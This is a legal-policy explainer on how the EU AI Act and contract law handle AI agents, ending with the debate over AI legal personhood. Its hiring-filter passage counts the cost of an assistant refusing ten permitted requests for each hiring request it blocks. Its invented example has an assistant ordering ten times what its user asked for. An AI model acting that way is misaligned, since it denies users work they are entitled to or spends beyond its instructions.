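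This is an improvement when a large AI company sells an assistant based on its own model, because one authority can examine both. Greta's assistant comes from a small company that rents its model, so the Austrian authority would supervise the assistant and the AI Office would supervise the model. Two nearly identical products can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office also needs help from national authorities to use force, for instance to enter a company's offices.

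The AI Act requires companies to report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. With an agent, the cause may be the model, an outside tool, the user's settings or a combination of these, and different companies hold the records needed to work out which part failed.

The AI Office struggles to hire the specialists needed to investigate this. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical jobs, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. The Office also has no clear source of the computing power it would need to test the most advanced agents itself.

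### Official guidance so far

In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. In May, the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported that the Commission had updated its answers to common questions to confirm that the Act covers agents. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems followed a week later.

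Neither document is binding, and the Commission calls its own views on agents "only preliminary". Two other sets of guidelines would probably help Greta more. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's plans for guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The first should explain when a user becomes a provider, and the second could explain how much drift counts as a substantial modification.

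The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. On 16 November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice, according to Uuk. This work is useful preparation, but it is still far from guidance on what companies should do.

### Proposed remedies and what they would cost

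Covering agents in the harmonised standards is the remedy that fits best into the existing law. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) summarises a 2025 report on the subject by The Future Society, a think tank. The report maps possible safety measures to the Act's articles and assigns them to companies along the value chain. According to Nannini and colleagues, it concluded that the standards then under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Amin Oueslati co-wrote this report and the two later critical papers with Gardhouse, so their conclusions are not independent.

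Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful about the drafts. The risk management draft requires companies to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. But the security draft was written before specialists published their main lists of attacks on agents, and doesn't yet reflect them.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how to manage data that it collects continuously, and what accuracy means if a task has no correct answer. Adding this would further delay standards that are already late. To save time, the standards bodies have decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote in the public enquiry, which leaves less opportunity to correct mistakes. Companies also dominate the committees, and the European Ombudsman has asked for more openness.

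For the most capable models, Gardhouse and Oueslati prefer guidance from the AI Office, because the duties for those models already apply. Guidance is much quicker to produce than a standard and easier to change. But a company can ignore it and argue in court that the Commission has misread the Act. The Office, which is small, would also have to keep the guidance up to date.

Other proposals concern the connections between agents. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* proposes shifting oversight to the "orchestration layer", the software that divides a task among agents and passes results between them. That is a sensible place to look for failures within a team of agents, because whoever runs this software can see what each agent was supposed to do. It wouldn't help with the restaurant tables, since the 40 assistants have no common coordinator. For such cases,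 Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. The Office might then see a pattern that no single company can see, though it would need more staff to look for one, and a central record of companies' weaknesses would attract hackers.

A bigger change would be to regulate developers instead of products. Gardhouse and colleagues point to laws in California and New York that base the strictest duties on who the developer is, so nobody has to guess what an agent will be used for. But these laws cover only large developers. The small company behind Greta's assistant would have no duties under them, although the developer of the model it uses might.

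A simpler remedy would be for the assistant to recognise a hiring task and ask Greta about it. Suppose customers make a million requests a day, of which 1,000 involve choosing between job applicants. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 950 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones. If the assistant refused every flagged request, it would turn down about ten unrelated requests for each hiring request it stopped. If it only asked whether the user was selecting an employee, and explained what the law requires, a false alarm would delay the user by a few seconds. Greta would at least know that she was about to use high-risk AI. But if the company sells the assistant only for email and bookings and excludes hiring everywhere, the Act doesn't require it to add even this check.

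## Have AI agents reopened the question of legal status?

AI agents have reopened the question among academics, but no EU institution appears to have revived electronic personhood. The new debate is largely about robots that "interact with third parties independently", a phrase in paragraph 59(f) that got little attention in 2017. Software agents now buy goods, negotiate prices and make promises to customers, and the AI Act does not determine whom those promises bind.

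Air Canada has already argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, and he sued. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument in February 2024 and ordered it to pay him about C$812. European courts won't accept the excuse "It wasn't me, it was my AI" either, according to *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping*, a guide by the German law firm Härting.

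### 1,000 biscuit tins

Suppose Greta, who runs the bakery in Graz, asks her assistant to order 100 Christmas biscuit tins with the bakery's name on them, at €9 each. The assistant orders 1,000 from Hugo, a wholesaler in Linz, who prints and delivers them. The bill is €9,000 instead of €900. Nobody else wants the extra 900 tins, so someone has to bear a loss of €8,100. (The example is invented.)

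The usual answer is that the assistant is a tool, so its order is Greta's order. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this view in a 2012 case about an airline's booking software, holding that a declaration comes from the person who uses a computer system, not the system. On this view Greta owes €9,000. That is harsh, but Hugo couldn't see what she had typed, and she chose the assistant and could have given it a spending limit.

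If a human employee had made the mistake, the case would fall under agency law, the rules on when one person can legally bind another. Greta would owe the €9,000 only if the employee had authority to order that many tins, or if she had given Hugo reason to think so. Otherwise Hugo could normally claim from the employee. A court could apply the same two tests to Greta's AI assistant, but Hugo couldn't claim from the assistant if both failed, because it has no money and can't be sued.

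Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to describe such problems but doubts that the usual remedies will work. An employer can offer a bonus, supervise the work or sue, but these may have little effect on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, also finds current agency law inadequate but would adapt it.

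Desai (2026) uses agency law only to find problems and looks to software design for solutions. Software design may constrain an agent more strongly than the law constrains a human. For example, Hugo's server could block any order above 500 tins until a person confirms it. This check would be cheaper than a lawsuit, but Hugo has little reason to build it if Greta always has to pay.

Contract law also releases people from some contracts they made by mistake. In Austria, Greta could cancel if Hugo caused the mistake, if he obviously should have noticed it, or if she told him before he had acted on the order. In Germany she could cancel more easily, but would normally have to cover Hugo's wasted costs. Judges have applied such rules to software. In 2005 the German court let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop for €245, because a software error had changed the correct price of €2,650.

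An AI agent makes this harder. If the assistant misread "100" as "1,000", the order didn't express what Greta wanted, much as if she had made a typing error. But if it noticed a discount for large orders and judged ten years' supply to be a bargain, that looks more like a bad business decision, which contract law normally doesn't excuse. With a language model, it may be impossible to find out which happened.

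It is also unclear whose knowledge counts if no human on either side saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in 2020, after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and expected, and refused to cancel the trades on the ground of mistake. That approach makes sense for a program with fixed rules, but the people who built Greta's assistant had no expectations about an order for biscuit tins.

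The company that supplies the assistant is probably best placed to prevent another such order. But Greta pays it €30 a month, and her contract may limit its liability to a year's fees. She would then get €360 and bear the other €7,740. The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her loss, because it excludes purely financial losses.

### Rules that keep the agent a tool

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not a defence by itself. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent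 will or legal personality".

Attribution settles only whose order it was. Greta could still rely on the rules about mistake, or make a claim against the company behind the assistant. Countries can also adopt an optional Article 8, under which Hugo may not rely on the order if two conditions are met:

- Greta could not reasonably have expected it;
- Hugo knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

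If Greta has bought 100 tins from Hugo every autumn for five years, he should probably have asked whether she meant to order 1,000. If she is a new customer, he had less reason to ask, since a chain of bakeries might well want that many. The other condition, that Greta could not reasonably have expected the error, may become harder to meet as people get used to agents' mistakes. UNCITRAL treats information about the system as relevant to what its user should expect, so a warning that the assistant sometimes gets quantities wrong could count against Greta.

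UNCITRAL also considered a rule for inferring what a party knew or intended from the design and operation of its system. The rule was close to the Singapore court's approach, but UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

For consumers, the most detailed proposal is the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025 by the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation that recommends legal reforms. The rules cover both the contract in which a consumer gets an assistant and the purchases the assistant then makes.

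The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the main protections. Article 6 requires suppliers to build in a way for consumers to confirm or object to the assistant's actions, or to let them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations, so if Elif wanted ten jars and her assistant bought 100, she might owe nothing. Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, such as a 2% commission that would earn the supplier €180 on Greta's mistaken order instead of €18.

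Article 22 can leave the shop with the loss even if it did nothing wrong, as Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, pointed out at the webinar. The ELI rules cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which might let the shop recover its loss from the company behind the assistant. Tang also thought that some liability rules might be too burdensome for suppliers, and Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, warned that some provisions could go too far and hold back innovation.

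Elif also needs Article 22 less than it seems, because EU law already lets consumers return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The article would matter more for a hotel room on a fixed date or for goods made to order, which the right to return doesn't cover.

Greta is a business, so neither set of consumer rules protects her. ELI and UNCITRAL are developing standard contract terms for businesses, and a working draft appeared in May 2026, which ELI has not yet approved. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) starts from the rule that the user bears the effects of the system's actions, and offers four options for unexpected actions. The most generous to Greta simply releases her. Another releases her only if she notifies Hugo promptly. The least generous lets her object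 and ask for a joint review, but it seems Hugo can say no.

Unlike Article 8 of the Model Law, none of these options depends on whether Hugo could have noticed the mistake, so the definition of "unexpected" matters a lot. Suppose the contract lets agents order up to 2,000 tins at a time. An order for 1,000 is unexpected under a definition based on the user's objectives, because Greta asked for 100, but not under one based on the contract's limits.

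### What the Commission is working on

The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* describes the problem as applying "human-centric contract laws" to transactions with or between AI systems. In July 2026, an expert group began helping the Commission write model contract terms and guidance on choosing an AI contracting system. Model terms bind only the companies that adopt them, and they can't create a new kind of legal person.

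Consumer law may need more than model terms. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) finds little guidance in EU law on who bears the risk when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit. He also discusses the button consumers must click to acknowledge that an order costs money. An agent that orders through a direct connection between computers doesn't use a button, and it is unclear whether it can give this acknowledgement for its user. Consumers don't have to honour an order if the shop failed to meet the button rule, so a shop that sells to agents may be unable to enforce those sales.

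Busch suggests requiring a human to confirm purchases above a certain value. With a threshold of €2,000, an assistant would have to ask before placing an order for €9,000 but not one for €900. Hacker and Holweg propose something similar for contracts in general, a "traffic light" system in which an agent's freedom depends on the risk of the task. They also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. If Greta had read the confirmation request before approving it, either safeguard would probably have helped her more than giving her assistant legal status.

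Busch wanted the Commission to address agents in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that it had scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. He expected limited amendments to existing law. Busch sits on the Commission's expert group and helped write the ELI rules that he recommends as inspiration. His paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

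None of these proposals gives agents legal status, and Parliament does not seem to have returned to the idea since it turned against it in 2020.

### The new arguments for a status

Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi, Giovanni Sartor and Gunther Teubner review the academic debate in *AI as Legal Persons*. They contrast theories that treat personhood as a single status with theories that treat it as a cluster of separate rights and duties. On the cluster view, a legislature could let an agent make contracts without letting it own anything, which is close to the partial capacity that Teubner has long supported. The four do not expect courts to recognise AI as a legal person unless legislation requires it.

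*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors, makes a more direct case. It treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems, which they can do without settling whether an AI is conscious. For instance, such a status could make contracts with an AI easier by giving the other side an identifiable party to sanction.

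Hugo already has such a party in Greta, who has a name, an address and a bakery. If the assistant were the buyer and had a fund of €2,000, Hugo would collect at most €2,000 of the €9,000 he is owed. The law could make Greta liable for the rest, but treating the assistant as her tool protects Hugo equally well and is simpler.

The argument works better for agents without a known owner. Suppose someone anonymous gives a trading agent €50,000 in cryptocurrency and abandons it. The agent pays for its own computing and keeps ordering goods. Under the Model Law, its orders are attributed to whoever uses it, but Hugo can't find that person, and eventually no one may be using it.

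Hugo would benefit from a right to sue the agent and collect from its €50,000, but this might not require personhood. In many countries a creditor can have a ship arrested and sold without first finding its owner, and a legislature could allow something similar for an agent's money. In both cases, a court would need a way to seize the cryptocurrency, which is difficult if only the agent has the keys.

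*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel and co-authors, focuses instead on the problem of identifying which AI acted. A court needs to know this before it can hold anyone liable, but agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear. About 700 agents running on two models from one company took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the number of culprits could be 700, two or one, depending on whether one counts agents, models or companies.

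Arbel and his co-authors want to tie every AI action to a responsible human and to sort AI systems into lasting units that the law can treat separately. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", owned by humans and run by an AI, that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

This is more practical than electronic personhood because a human owner would be on record. But much of the benefit comes from that record, and the register that Parliament suggested in 2017 could have provided some of that benefit without a new kind of company. If the owners' liability is limited, they again have less reason to prevent accidents.

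In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a reason for legal status that has little to do with compensation. They argue that capable AI systems with their own goals would have more reason to cooperate with humans if they could own property and enforce contracts, because they would have something to lose from a conflict. This may be true of systems with stable, long-term goals, but testing it by granting these rights would be risky, because an AI that turned out to be hostile would then have legally protected money.

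### Bans in American states

Several US states, by contrast, have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying, and make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause.

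These bans take away little for now, because no AI had the status they forbid. They also make it harder for a company to try Air Canada's defence. But they don't necessarily stop an AI from using an ordinary company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws would allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would make this harder. In Germany and Austria, a GmbH must have a human managing director, though that person could do whatever the software recommends.

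### Which of the old objections still hold?

Nevejans could not imagine a machine conducting its own legal affairs within the 10 to 15 years after 2016. Agents can now read a court's letter, draft a reply and compare settlement offers, so this part of her case is weaker today. More capable machines remove an obstacle to legal status without giving a reason to grant it. The table sorts the main objections of 2016 to 2018 by whether they depended on the technology of the time.

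| Objection | Did it depend on what machines could do? | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters overrate what robots can do | Yes | Much weaker |
| A machine can't act in law by itself | Mostly | Weaker, though a court still needs someone it can compel to obey |
| People can trace the human contribution to a machine's actions | Partly | True for Greta's assistant, but doubtful for an agent whose owner is unknown |
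| Insurance would compensate victims better | No | Still holds where insurers offer the cover |
| A legal person with little money shields the people behind it | No | Stronger, because another software agent costs almost nothing to set up |
| Copies could count as one person or as thousands | No | Stronger, for the same reason |
| Legal personality would give machines human rights | No | Still weak against a status limited to contracts and property |

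Better technology also doesn't remove the limits on the EU's power to create such a status, and most contract law remains national. If Greta and Hugo can't agree on who pays for the tins, an Austrian court will have to decide under rules on mistake that predate computers.
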